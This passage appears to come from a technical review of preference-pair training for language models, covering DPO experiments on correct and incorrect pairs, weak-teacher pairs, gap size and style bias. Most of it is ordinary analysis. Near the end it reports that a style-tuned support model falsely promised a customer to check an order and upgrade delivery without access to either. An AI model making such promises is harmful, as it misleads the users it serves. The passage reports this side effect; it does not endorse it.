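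*Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025) reports a large advantage for GRPO over DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, with GSM8K scores of 72.0% and 43.5%. At 14 billion parameters the gap was 1.5 points, or three of the 200 test questions. The 7B result is weak evidence about the two losses, because DPO trained on a public set of 1,200 pairs, while GRPO trained on the model's own answers and had extra rewards for correct formatting. In Li's tests, the same 7B model scored 75.8% without further training, which is higher than both trained versions, although the prompts and numerical precision differed.

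### Solving problems and checking answers

Pairs can also train a model to check answers. Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, made two sets of pairs from 2,000 GSM8K problems and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each. Each solving pair contained a correct solution and an incorrect one. For the checking pairs, the model received a problem with a proposed answer and wrote a check ending in PASS or FAIL, and the chosen check had the right verdict. Nikazad and Ramanujan then had each model solve test problems and check its own answers.

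| Training | Problems solved | Own errors flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% (291 of 350) | 67.8% (40 of 59) | 13.4% (39 of 291) |
| Solving pairs | 86.6% (303 of 350) | 44.7% (21 of 47) | 10.2% (31 of 303) |
| Checking pairs | 83.6% (209 of 250) | 46.3% (19 of 41) | 4.3% (9 of 209) |

The model solved 12 more of the 350 problems after training on solving pairs, which could be chance. The drop in false alarms after training on checking pairs is too large to be chance, and Nikazad and Ramanujan take it as a sign of better checking. But after this training the model also missed more than half of its own errors, up from a third, and flagged 11% of all answers, down from 23%. So it mainly became more willing to approve answers and did not get better at telling right from wrong.

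An imbalance in the pairs could produce this result. If most of the proposed answers were correct, a model could satisfy most pairs by always approving. This shortcut would not work on the balanced fact-checking pairs described earlier.

Training on solving pairs also made the model worse at catching its errors, even though these pairs contain no verdicts. Nikazad and Ramanujan suspect that preference training makes a model more confident in general. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because a model that solves more problems fails mainly on the difficult ones.

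### Code labelled by running it

Nechnech and colleagues trained three code models on programs labelled by unit tests. They used DPO and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on single responses marked good or bad rather than on pairs. KTO pushes the gain in log-probability above a reference point for good responses and below it for bad ones. The reference point reflects how far the model has drifted overall. Their own method adds labels for individual functions to KTO. The table shows results on BigCodeBench-Hard, a benchmark of 148 tasks, so each task is worth 0.7 points.

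| Training | Qwen, 1.5B | Qwen, 3B | DeepSeek, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| DPO | 5.4% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| KTO | 6.1% | 11.5% | 12.2% |
| KTO with function labels | 6.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% |

With DPO, the smallest model solved no additional tasks, the 3B model solved two more and the largest model solved one more. Adding function labels to KTO raised its total by one or two tasks. Nechnech and colleagues report this as a relative improvement of up to 11.5%, but the absolute gain is small. KTO with function labels also scored higher than KTO without them across three random seeds and on a second hard benchmark. On easier benchmarks, all the methods scored similarly, and DPO slightly lowered the 3B model's score on HumanEval.

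The function labels were accurate. When the researchers took failing programs and replaced the functions that had failed their own tests with reference versions, 74.9% of the programs passed. Replacing the same number of functions at random repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed repaired 1.2%. Even so, training with this information about where programs go wrong produced only small gains. One reason may be that the models had already been extensively fine-tuned and the new training was light, with a single pass over at most 11,440 programs.

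The comparison includes neither training on the passing programs alone nor reinforcement learning, so it cannot show whether the failing programs helped or whether GRPO would have produced a larger gain from the same tests.

### Variation between runs and benchmarks near their ceiling

Most of these experiments trained one model per method, so small differences could be due to chance. Li's study shows that variation between runs can be large and easy to miss. At first, repeated DPO runs on the 1.5B model all scored exactly 51.18% despite different seeds, because a software fault gave every run the data in the same order. After Li fixed the fault, DPO averaged 49.1% at that size. Two runs of the 3B model scored 16.5% and 12.4%, a gap larger than many of the differences between methods in this field. The fault lay in how Li's code used a common PyTorch component, so other studies may have it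 too.

The benchmarks also limit how well these experiments can distinguish between methods. The Qwen3-4B models that Zhang and Stratos trained all scored between 92.5% and 93.5% on Math500, so the best and worst methods were five problems apart. Leading models now solve nearly all of GSM8K and Math500. The harder AIME sets leave more room for improvement, but each year's set has only 30 problems, so a few lucky answers can change how the methods rank.

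Li's ranking of imitation and DPO also depended on model size, reversing between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The direct comparisons of DPO with GRPO use models of at most 14 billion parameters, and the largest model in any of these experiments is Llama-2-70B, from 2023. Rankings from small models may therefore not hold for the much larger ones now in use.

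## Experiments on which difference within a pair does the teaching

A correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem usually differ in more than the final answer. One may also be clearer, shorter or better planned, and DPO trains on all these differences at once. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much the final answer contributes by training a model on pairs with every combination of correct and incorrect answers.

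### Four combinations of right and wrong

They sampled solutions to 3,500 maths problems from Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model from Nvidia, and used them to train the larger Nemotron-8B with DPO. The table gives the average score on seven maths benchmarks and a science score based on MMLU-Pro (a broad exam) and TheoremQA (whose questions each require a theorem). The untrained model's science score is the mean of its separate results on those two tests.

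| Chosen over rejected | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.1% | 56.65% |
| Correct over incorrect | 73.0% | 57.26% |
| Correct over correct | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.72% |
| Incorrect over correct | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.63% |
| Incorrect over incorrect | 71.9% | 57.09% |

Training the model to prefer right answers to wrong ones gave the best maths score. But the model also improved when it was trained to prefer wrong answers to right ones, and pairs of two wrong answers gave the weakest result. Lee and colleagues conclude that correctness contributes to the training signal but doesn't dominate it, and that much of the rest comes from the quality of the reasoning.

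Chance could explain many of these differences, since the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. If the seven maths benchmarks are their usual sizes, random sampling of answers alone gives each average a standard error of up to 0.7 points, and the difference between two averages a standard error of up to 1.0 points. The best and worst sets are 1.1 points apart. The 1.9-point gain from the usual order is probably real, but the 0.8-point gain from pairs of wrong answers may not be. The researchers also kept the best-performing checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each run, which tends to favour trained models over the untrained one.

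On science, the two sets with an incorrect rejected response scored slightly higher than the two with a correct one. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning may transfer better than learning to imitate correct solutions. However, TheoremQA has only 800 questions, so the science average has a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is larger than the whole spread in the table.

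The test is also weak evidence about the effect of reasoning quality. Both solutions in a pair came from the same model, and the researchers describe no rule for choosing the better-reasoned of two correct solutions. If they chose at random, the chosen solutions were on average no better reasoned than the rejected ones.

### Five measures of reasoning quality

Other experiments in the same paper address reasoning quality more directly. A judge model rated each solution from 1 to 5 on five measures:

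- **Factuality:** whether it uses the values and conditions given in the problem.
- **Strategy coherence:** whether the overall plan suits the problem.
- **Step coherence:** whether each step follows from the one before.
- **Computational precision:** whether the arithmetic and algebra are free of errors.
- **Signal-to-noise:** whether it avoids repetition and digressions.

Lee and colleagues took all the rejected responses from s1-3B, a weak reasoning model, and the chosen responses from each of six stronger models in turn. The gap between chosen and rejected responses grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points in step coherence and from 1.06 to 1.77 in factuality from the weakest of the six models to the strongest. Maths scores after training hardly changed, but science and coding scores rose.

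They recommend making the capability gap between the two models as wide as possible. But the rejected responses always came from the same model, so a wider gap always meant better chosen responses too, and the gains could come from either the gap or the better responses. The gap also widened on all five measures together, so this experiment can't show which measure matters.

To separate the effects of the measures, the researchers ranked 16,500 pairs by the gap on each measure and trained on the top 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. The untrained model averaged about 56.4% on the four hardest maths benchmarks, and training on all the pairs raised this to 60%. Models trained on 5,000 pairs all scored within 0.65 points of that 60%, and the best model trained on 1,000 pairs scored 2.3 points above the untrained model.

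Step coherence was the most consistent criterion, although 87% of its top 1,000 pairs were also in the top 1,000 for strategy coherence. The paper reports no comparison with randomly drawn pairs, so although 5,000 pairs were enough here, the results don't show that selecting them by quality helped.

Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*, built pairs in which both answers were correct. Their model, Qwen3-0.6B, solved each problem several times. A separately tuned copy then condensed the successful solutions into one short explanation that kept the steps they shared. The explanation became the chosen response, and the longer successful solutions became the rejected ones. Across five runs, DPO on these pairs beat other ways of training the model on its own reasoning, with larger gains on logic and medical questions than on maths.

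Both responses in these pairs reach the correct final answer, so the model must be learning from some other difference. That difference could be the focus on shared steps, as Cho and colleagues argue, but it could also be brevity, or subject knowledge that the tuned copy had picked up from the training set. Yao and others had earlier trained on pairs in which both answers were wrong but the chosen one was closer to the truth, and this improved performance on knowledge puzzles and short biographies.

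### Weak responses that improve a stronger model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that training on pairs can make a model better than the chosen responses, as long as those are better than the rejected ones. They removed from UltraFeedback all responses from models about as strong as the two Llama models they planned to train, or stronger. They then trained the Llama models on the remaining data, either to imitate the chosen responses or with DPO on the pairs. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

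| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Imitation of the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

The same chosen responses harmed both models as examples to copy and helped slightly as the better half of a pair.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether it mattered which response in each pair was preferred. They paired Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 50,000 prompts with those of the weaker Llama-3.2-3B. Training the 8B model to prefer its own answers raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered the average to 63.2. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7. Reversing the preference also removed the effect in a toy experiment on bold headings, described in a later section.

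Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on the full training recipe of Tülu 3, an openly documented set of models. Tülu 3's preference data contains responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored those responses at a cost of about $10,000. The simpler dataset takes every chosen response from Qwen2.5-3B and every rejected one from Qwen2.5-1.5B, with no judge. The researchers trained the same starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, separately on each dataset.

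| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 | 40.9 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 36.1 |
| Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 32.8 |

The simple recipe's lead over the Tülu 3 data comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model. The two are level on the other ten benchmarks. The top result is the best of five random seeds, but the Tülu 3 developers also picked their best seed. The recipe also worked on another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, and the developers of Olmo 3 later adopted the idea.

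The Qwen models are weak only on average, and their scores vary widely by subject. Qwen2.5-3B scores 63.1 on MATH, about twice the starting model's 31.2, and the 1.5B model that wrote the rejected responses scores 41.6. The gain on MATH is therefore no evidence that a model can surpass the models that wrote its training responses. GSM8K is a cleaner test because Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 66.2 there, well below the starting model's 76.0. Training on pairs that preferred the 1.5B model's answers to a 0.5B model's still raised the starting model's score to 79.8.

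Model size is a rough label of quality, because the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. GPT-4o's judgments matched the size labels on 80.5% of the pairs. When the researchers relabelled the pairs using GPT-4o's judgments, the trained model averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 with the size labels. The method evidently works even when many pairs are in the wrong order, provided most are correct.

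A larger model may also be worse in some respects. Qwen2.5-3B is less resistant than Qwen2.5-1.5B to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. Training on this pairing lowered the student's average resistance from 90.1 to 74.7, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the student learned this difference in resistance too. That can't be the whole explanation, because pairing Llama-3.2-3B with Llama-3.2-1B also lowered the score, to 82.0, even though the larger Llama model resists jailbreaks better.

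### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, in which a model sorts points into two classes according to which side of a plane they fall on. Such a model amounts to a direction $\theta$, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and the true direction $\theta^*$. Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, label every point, and the student learns to prefer the labels of $\theta_c$, the more accurate one. Averaged over the data, each step moves the student along

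$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. The cosines of their angles to the true direction are then 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. Imitating the better teacher pulls the student towards a less accurate direction than its own. But the difference between the teachers has a component of 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28 along the true direction, so preference training pushes the student towards the true direction.

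The difference also contains the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, random errors are almost perpendicular to the student's own errors, so at first they do little harm. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs like these improve the student. If training continues too long, the errors build up and the benefit disappears.

The proof therefore assumes that the teachers' mistakes are unrelated to the student's. The studies of model judges found that language models often share mistakes, and training could worsen a mistake that the student shares with the better teacher.

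### The case for the chosen response

Pan and colleagues disagree about what matters most. They argue that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines the result of DPO, and that the quality of the rejected ones often matters little. Their main theorem describes the model that minimises the DPO loss. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, with the two sides drawn independently. Then

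$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A response gains probability if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. This result doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model. If beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel and the trained model reproduces the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues infer from this that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become.

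That limit applies only to the special case. In general, the formula depends on the ratio of a response's share of the chosen side to its share of the rejected side, so halving its rejected share has the same effect as doubling its chosen share. The following invented example sets beta to 1.

| | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Chosen responses | 10% | 60% | 30% |
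| Rejected responses | 2% | 48% | 50% |
| Ideal model after DPO | 55% | 35% | 10% |

The chosen responses are worse than the reference model's own, but the ideal model's responses are much better than either. Good answers are rare among the chosen responses but five times rarer among the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues' theorem therefore predicts the kind of gain that Geng and colleagues observed.

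The formula gives little guidance for pairs labelled by a perfect verifier, because the ratio is infinite for every correct answer in the data. This is the same problem that arose earlier with labels that are certain.

According to a second theorem, a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a response that appears nowhere in the data. The theorem assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, but in the likelihood displacement experiments, training greatly changed the probabilities of answers that were in no pair.

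One form of online DPO pairs fixed chosen responses with rejected ones that the current model writes. A model's own samples give no push on average, because raising the probability of some means lowering that of others. When beta is small, the effect of the rejected responses therefore mostly cancels out, leaving imitation of the chosen responses plus a penalty for drift. In a test on UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 79.7 on GSM8K, compared with 35.8 and 79.5 for plain imitation.

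This equivalence doesn't hold for pairs of correct and incorrect responses. If the rejected responses are only the model's wrong answers, their average effect on the model no longer cancels out, and it lowers the model's total probability of answering incorrectly.

### Fixing one side and varying the other

To test their claim, Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs made from these responses, keeping one side of the pairs fixed while varying the other, and averaged the results of three runs.

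| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 79.0 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Worsening the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9 points, even though that change covered a wider range of reward scores. Per point of reward, improving the chosen response had about five times the effect. On GSM8K, the gains were 1.1 and 1.4 points respectively, so improving the chosen response had no advantage there.

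They also compared datasets with identical chosen responses but different reward gaps between chosen and rejected responses. Widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 points raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.6 to 33.0, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 in another comparison raised the score from 28.4 to 29.2. Raising the quality of the chosen responses by two or three reward points while keeping the gap about the same added 7 to 9 points. These comparisons strongly suggest that, for answers to everyday requests, the quality of the chosen response matters more than the gap. GSM8K scores again changed much less, and were slightly lower with the wider gap in both comparisons with identical chosen responses.

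### How wide the gap should be

The quality gap between the two responses in a pair can be too small to learn from. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate samples of the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap in ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two datasets made the student worse. In both, the 72B model's answers were the preferred responses, and the rejected ones came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. The preferred and rejected responses were all far better than the student's own, and both kinds became less likely during training, so the student may have unlearned good behaviour.

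Very large gaps helped less in two other studies. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a judge that scored responses from 0 to 9. Training on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave an average score 1.3 points higher than training on pairs with a gap of 1, and 5.4 points higher than training on pairs with a gap of 4 or more. They also varied the chosen response's score while keeping the spread of gaps similar. Pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 outperformed, by 9.4 points, pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less, which supports Pan and colleagues.

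Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 responses per prompt from the model in training and scored them with a reward model. They picked seven responses: the highest scorer, the lowest, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They made a training set from each of the 21 possible pairings and trained four models on each set. Training usually worked best when a high-scoring response was paired with the one two standard deviations below the mean, rather than with the lowest scorer.

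Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained to prefer responses two standard deviations above the mean to responses two below it. This was about 3 points higher than with the usual pairing of best and worst responses. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the score was only 34.6%. Pairing best with worst produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, possibly because the worst of 200 samples may contain faults that the model seldom produces anyway.

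Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend using the worst of five samples as the rejected response and the best of as many samples as the developer's budget allows as the chosen one. If scores follow a normal curve, the lowest of five lies on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the rejected response is an ordinary poor answer rather than an extreme one.

These thresholds don't transfer from one study to another. An average gap of 0.55 on a five-point scale can include many pairs with wide gaps and some with reversed gaps, while He and colleagues sorted pairs individually. A pass-or-fail verifier doesn't measure the size of the gap.

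### Mixing the model's own responses with others

Where the responses come from can matter more than the gap between them. He et al. sampled responses from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and other open models, and kept the spread of gaps the same across mixtures. Pairing one response from Tülu with one from another model, in either order, beat using pairs only from other models by 1.4 points and pairs only from Tülu by 2.6 points.

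The results depended heavily on which source supplied the chosen responses. When all the chosen responses came from the model and all the rejected ones from elsewhere, the average over three benchmarks was 23.4, against 29.4 for the mixed order. When the sources were swapped, it was 15.9. The untrained model averages 16.9 on the same benchmarks, so training in the swapped order achieved almost nothing overall and mainly harmed one of the three, though He and colleagues describe the result as a catastrophic collapse. Because each source always appeared on the same side, the model could learn to tell the sources apart instead of learning what made an answer better, and they suggest that it did.

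The swapped arrangement resembles the online set-up of Pan and colleagues, which got good results with chosen responses from elsewhere and rejected responses from the model. Those rejected responses were fresh and unselected, so the push against them mostly cancelled out. In contrast, the experiment by He and colleagues used a fixed set of low-scoring responses, and training kept pushing the model away from its own earlier writing.

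In another test, Pan and colleagues added a small share of the model's own responses to the training pairs. For 10% of the pairs, they took the best of eight samples from the starting model. This sample replaced the chosen response if it scored higher than that response, and replaced the rejected response otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 and the GSM8K score from 80.8 to 82.2, while the score on a truthfulness benchmark fell by about 2 points. When the existing chosen responses were poorer, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. Replacing 20% instead of 10% brought no further gain in either case.

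These mixtures matter for correct–incorrect pairs because developers often add reference solutions for problems that the model never solves. In each of these pairs, the chosen response comes from outside the model and the rejected one comes from the model itself, the arrangement that worked worst for He and colleagues. The risk is smaller in a mostly on-policy dataset because the model wrote both responses in the other pairs.

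### Does quality matter beyond a threshold?

Geng and colleagues found that better chosen responses stopped helping once they came from a model about as strong as the student. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B Qwen model beat imitation of the 72B model, and chosen responses from larger models helped little more. This was despite a comparison that favoured larger models, since it used the best dataset for each chosen model and a larger model could be paired with more models. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found the biggest improvement on AlpacaEval 2 when the quality of the chosen responses rose from high to best, the top step of their scale.

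Both groups started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so their disagreement doesn't come from the starting model. Much of it comes from the choice of measure. Geng and colleagues report an average over eleven benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2, so the 10.7-point rise that Pan and colleagues found on AlpacaEval 2 would add only about 1 point to that average. He and colleagues, who also found large gains from improving the chosen responses, tested on six benchmarks, several of which use a judge model to score open-ended answers.

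The studies also differed in their data. Geng and colleagues changed the chosen responses by using a larger model for every prompt. Pan and colleagues chose the response to each prompt that a reward model scored highest, which favours whatever that model scores highly, including style. A judge model may well score the same things highly. Geng and colleagues also searched for the best learning rate and beta separately for each dataset, which could have narrowed the differences in their results, while Pan and colleagues used one setting throughout.

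In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, maths results after training hardly depended on which source the chosen responses came from. The weakest source, s1-7B, averages about 51% on the seven maths benchmarks, compared with 71% for the student and 74% for the strongest source. The results therefore fit neither a strong effect of chosen quality nor a threshold at the student's own level. There is good evidence that better chosen responses keep helping on open-ended requests, but the evidence for maths is weak.

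### Why reversing the order hurt in one study and not in the other

The results of the two reversal experiments are more similar than they seem. The usual order beat the reversed one by 1.1 points in the Llama experiment by Geng and colleagues, and by at most 1.1 points in the four-combination test on Nemotron. They differ in how the scores compare with the starting score. With Llama, the usual order raised the score and the reversed order lowered it, whereas with Nemotron both orders raised it.

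The Nemotron pattern is surprising given the DPO gradient. At the start of training, swapping the two responses in a pair exactly reverses the step's direction. If a small move one way improves the model, the same move the other way should harm it by about as much. Lee and colleagues used a very low learning rate, a tenth of Pan and colleagues' peak rate, so their model probably didn't move far. Chance and the choice of the best checkpoint could each lift both scores above the untrained model's.

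Training in either order may also have the same real effect, such as concentrating probability on the model's most likely outputs. Nemotron-8B is usually right on these benchmarks, so giving its usual answer more often would raise its score whichever response was labeled as chosen. Measuring how varied its answers are before and after training would test this.

The two studies also reversed different kinds of pairs. Geng and colleagues reversed pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model, so the student learned to prefer the weaker model's detail, wording and reasoning along with its mistakes. They trained on 50,000 pairs from many kinds of task and tested on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, maths, coding and conversation. Lee and colleagues reversed pairs of solutions by one model to the same maths problem, which share most of their style and differ less overall.

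Labelling errors may have further weakened the effect of the maths reversal. Nemotron-4B solves 93% of the problems in MATH, and when a model is this accurate, many of the answers a verifier rejects can be correct, as in the earlier recall example. Some of the "incorrect over correct" pairs could therefore have contained two correct answers, and reversing those pairs would not teach the model anything false.

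## Experiments and case reports on style

Developers also use preference pairs to change a model's writing style, such as its tone, the length of its answers, or how often it uses headings. DPO trains on every difference between the two responses, so both should have the same content and differ only in the wanted feature. They don't have to match word for word, because accidental differences favour the chosen response about as often as the rejected one and mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs.

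### Three bold headings preferred to two

Geng and colleagues tested this with the number of bold sections in a response, which a program can count. They added a request for bold sections to prompts from Tülu 3's training data and had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer with an exact number of them. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples and counted the bold sections in its answers to new prompts.

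| Training | Sections in chosen response | Sections in rejected response | Sections the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 9 | | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 3 | | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 2 | | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three sections lowered the number of sections in its answers to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three sections over answers with two raised the number to 81.1, although no response in those pairs had more than three. In a sample answer, the model trained on these preferences put nearly every word in bold. Reversing the preference lowered the number of sections, and pairs with equal numbers of sections left it almost unchanged, so the increase came from which response was preferred and not from DPO in general.

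The pairs taught the model to use more bold text but gave it no information about when to stop. Imitation also overshot when the examples had nine sections, but by much less. The figure of 81.1 may be an extreme case, because the researchers chose the learning rate and beta on a validation set, and if they chose the settings that gave the most sections, they also chose the largest overshoot. A developer who wants about three headings could add pairs in which a response with three headings is preferred to one with ten. Counting headings during training would also help, since the loss can keep falling while the answers become unreadable.

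### OpenAI's friendly support agent

OpenAI's guide uses the method to give a support assistant for the fictional Good Vibes Corp an energetic, friendly voice. GPT-4.1 mini expanded ten customer questions into 500 and answered each one twice, first with instructions to be outrageously friendly and then with instructions to be terse, without empathy or politeness. The friendly reply became the chosen response. OpenAI trained the same model on 400 of the pairs and kept 50 for testing.

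GPT-4.1 scored replies from 0 to 4 for enthusiasm and friendliness. The average was 2.525 before training and rose by 0.45. The guide's one sample reply became warmer but has none of the emojis that fill the training example, so it shows no sign of the overshoot seen with headings.

This demonstration, which had no controls, shows that the service can process such pairs and that the tone score rose afterwards. It doesn't show that the pairs were necessary, because OpenAI did not try training the model to imitate the friendly replies alone, or giving it the instruction that had produced them. The test questions also came from the same ten seeds as the training questions.

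The pairs differ in more than tone. In the guide's training example, the friendly reply has 48 words and offers to track the order, while the terse one has seven words. The sample reply after training suggests a side effect. When asked about faster delivery, the original model said it depended on the store's policies. The trained model said there was "a good chance" of an upgrade and promised to check the order, although it had access to neither the policies nor the order. The judge scored only tone, so a false promise would not have lowered the score.

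### When style predicts the label

A dataset can teach style even if nobody intends it to. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse a simplified model that scores a response as a weighted sum of features, such as its correctness and its length. Write $\phi(x,y)$ for the list of feature values. The first DPO step then changes the weights in proportion to

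$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)\big]$$

If the chosen responses are longer on average, the model starts learning to write longer responses at the first training step. More pairs from the same source don't help, because the average difference in length stays the same.

Whether the habit lasts depends on how well the model can recognise correctness. Suppose the longer response is correct in 80% of pairs. If the model could recognise the correct response every time, their equations imply that length would get 60% as much weight as correctness at the first step but none once training had settled. If it recognised the correct response in 90% of pairs, and its mistakes were unrelated to length, length would start with 75% as much weight as correctness and settle at 42%. Length keeps some weight because it helps with the pairs in which the model fails to recognise the correct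 response. Correct–incorrect pairs are therefore most likely to teach a model to favour length on hard problems, where length is easier to detect than correctness.

Studies of models' internal activity also suggest that preference training relies heavily on style. These studies use sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into features people can try to label.

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) found that preference tuning of a small Gemma model most strongly amplified features for punctuation and document structure. *DSPA* (2026) classified the features that separate preferred from rejected text. Its two sets contained 5 and 7 features about content, compared with 18 in a random set, and far more features for managing the flow of conversation.

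### Matched pairs as a remedy

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose adding *ties*, pairs of equally good responses that differ in style, and labelling them at random. Since each response wins half the time, the average loss on a tie is

$$\tfrac12\log(1+e^{-\beta m})+\tfrac12\log(1+e^{\beta m})$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.693, when the margin $m$ is zero. It rises to 0.753 at a margin of 7 with $\beta = 0.1$, so training pushes the margin back towards zero, where the model has no preference between the two styles. In the reported experiments, training with ties reduced language models' reliance on style without lowering accuracy on data like the training set.

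Training on a tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the two responses. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks candidate ties by the size of the model's margin, whichever response it favours, and trains on those with the largest margins. This achieved a similar reduction to random selection with fewer ties.

Training on ties requires someone to decide that two responses are equally good. In the discussion of the post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a commenter points out that a careful judge can only certify that two answers look equal on close inspection. The reply concedes that ties can't take a model beyond that standard, but says they can still reduce its reliance on cruder cues.

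### Correct answers among the rejected responses

Some datasets contain ties mislabelled as correct–incorrect pairs. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) taught models new facts by further training on text, then built pairs with a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. A judge model rated the rejected answer as factually correct, meaning the pair differed only in style, in about two thirds of the pairs in a set about long stories and 85% of those in a set about facts that change over time.

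The remedy is to reverse the style-only pairs and weight them so that their effect on style cancels that of the pairs containing a real error. If two in every five pairs contain a real error and have a weight of 1, each of the other three gets a weight of 2/3, since 2 × 1 − 3 × 2/3 = 0.

| Training after the new facts | Story questions | Changing facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| DPO | 52.8% to 56.5% | 73.8% |
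| SamPO, a length correction | 57.3% | |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

The DPO range covers three learning rates. The story results use each run's best checkpoint. The new method's best scores had a standard deviation of 1.75 points across three seeds, so SamPO's gain could be due to chance. The drop on changing facts is much larger. DPO had made correct answers less likely because they were in the wrong style.

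Discarding the style-only pairs brought no clear gain on the story questions. Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that the reversed pairs helped by cancelling the style signal. But a reversed pair also rewards the model for a correct answer of its own, and discarding the pair removes that reward too, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### How much length people reward

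*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) measured length bias in MultiPref, a public dataset with 30,847 judgments by 227 people. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, people preferred the longer one about 73% of the time. They preferred responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain ones about as often. Some of these preferences may be justified, since a longer answer can be more complete.

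They trained two models on these judgments and compared several corrections. The table gives the average answer length in tokens.

| Training | Qwen, 0.5B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | 310 |
| DPO | 385 | 378 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 344 |
| R-DPO | 311 | 317 |
| SamPO | 421 | 383 |

DPO added 96 tokens to the smaller model's answers and 68 to the larger one's. It barely changed how often either model used Markdown, although people favoured Markdown as strongly as they favoured longer answers. A bias in the labels therefore doesn't always show up in the answers to the same degree.

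BA-DPO, their own method, adds a bias term $b$ to the scaled margin:

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(\beta m+b)}\big)$$

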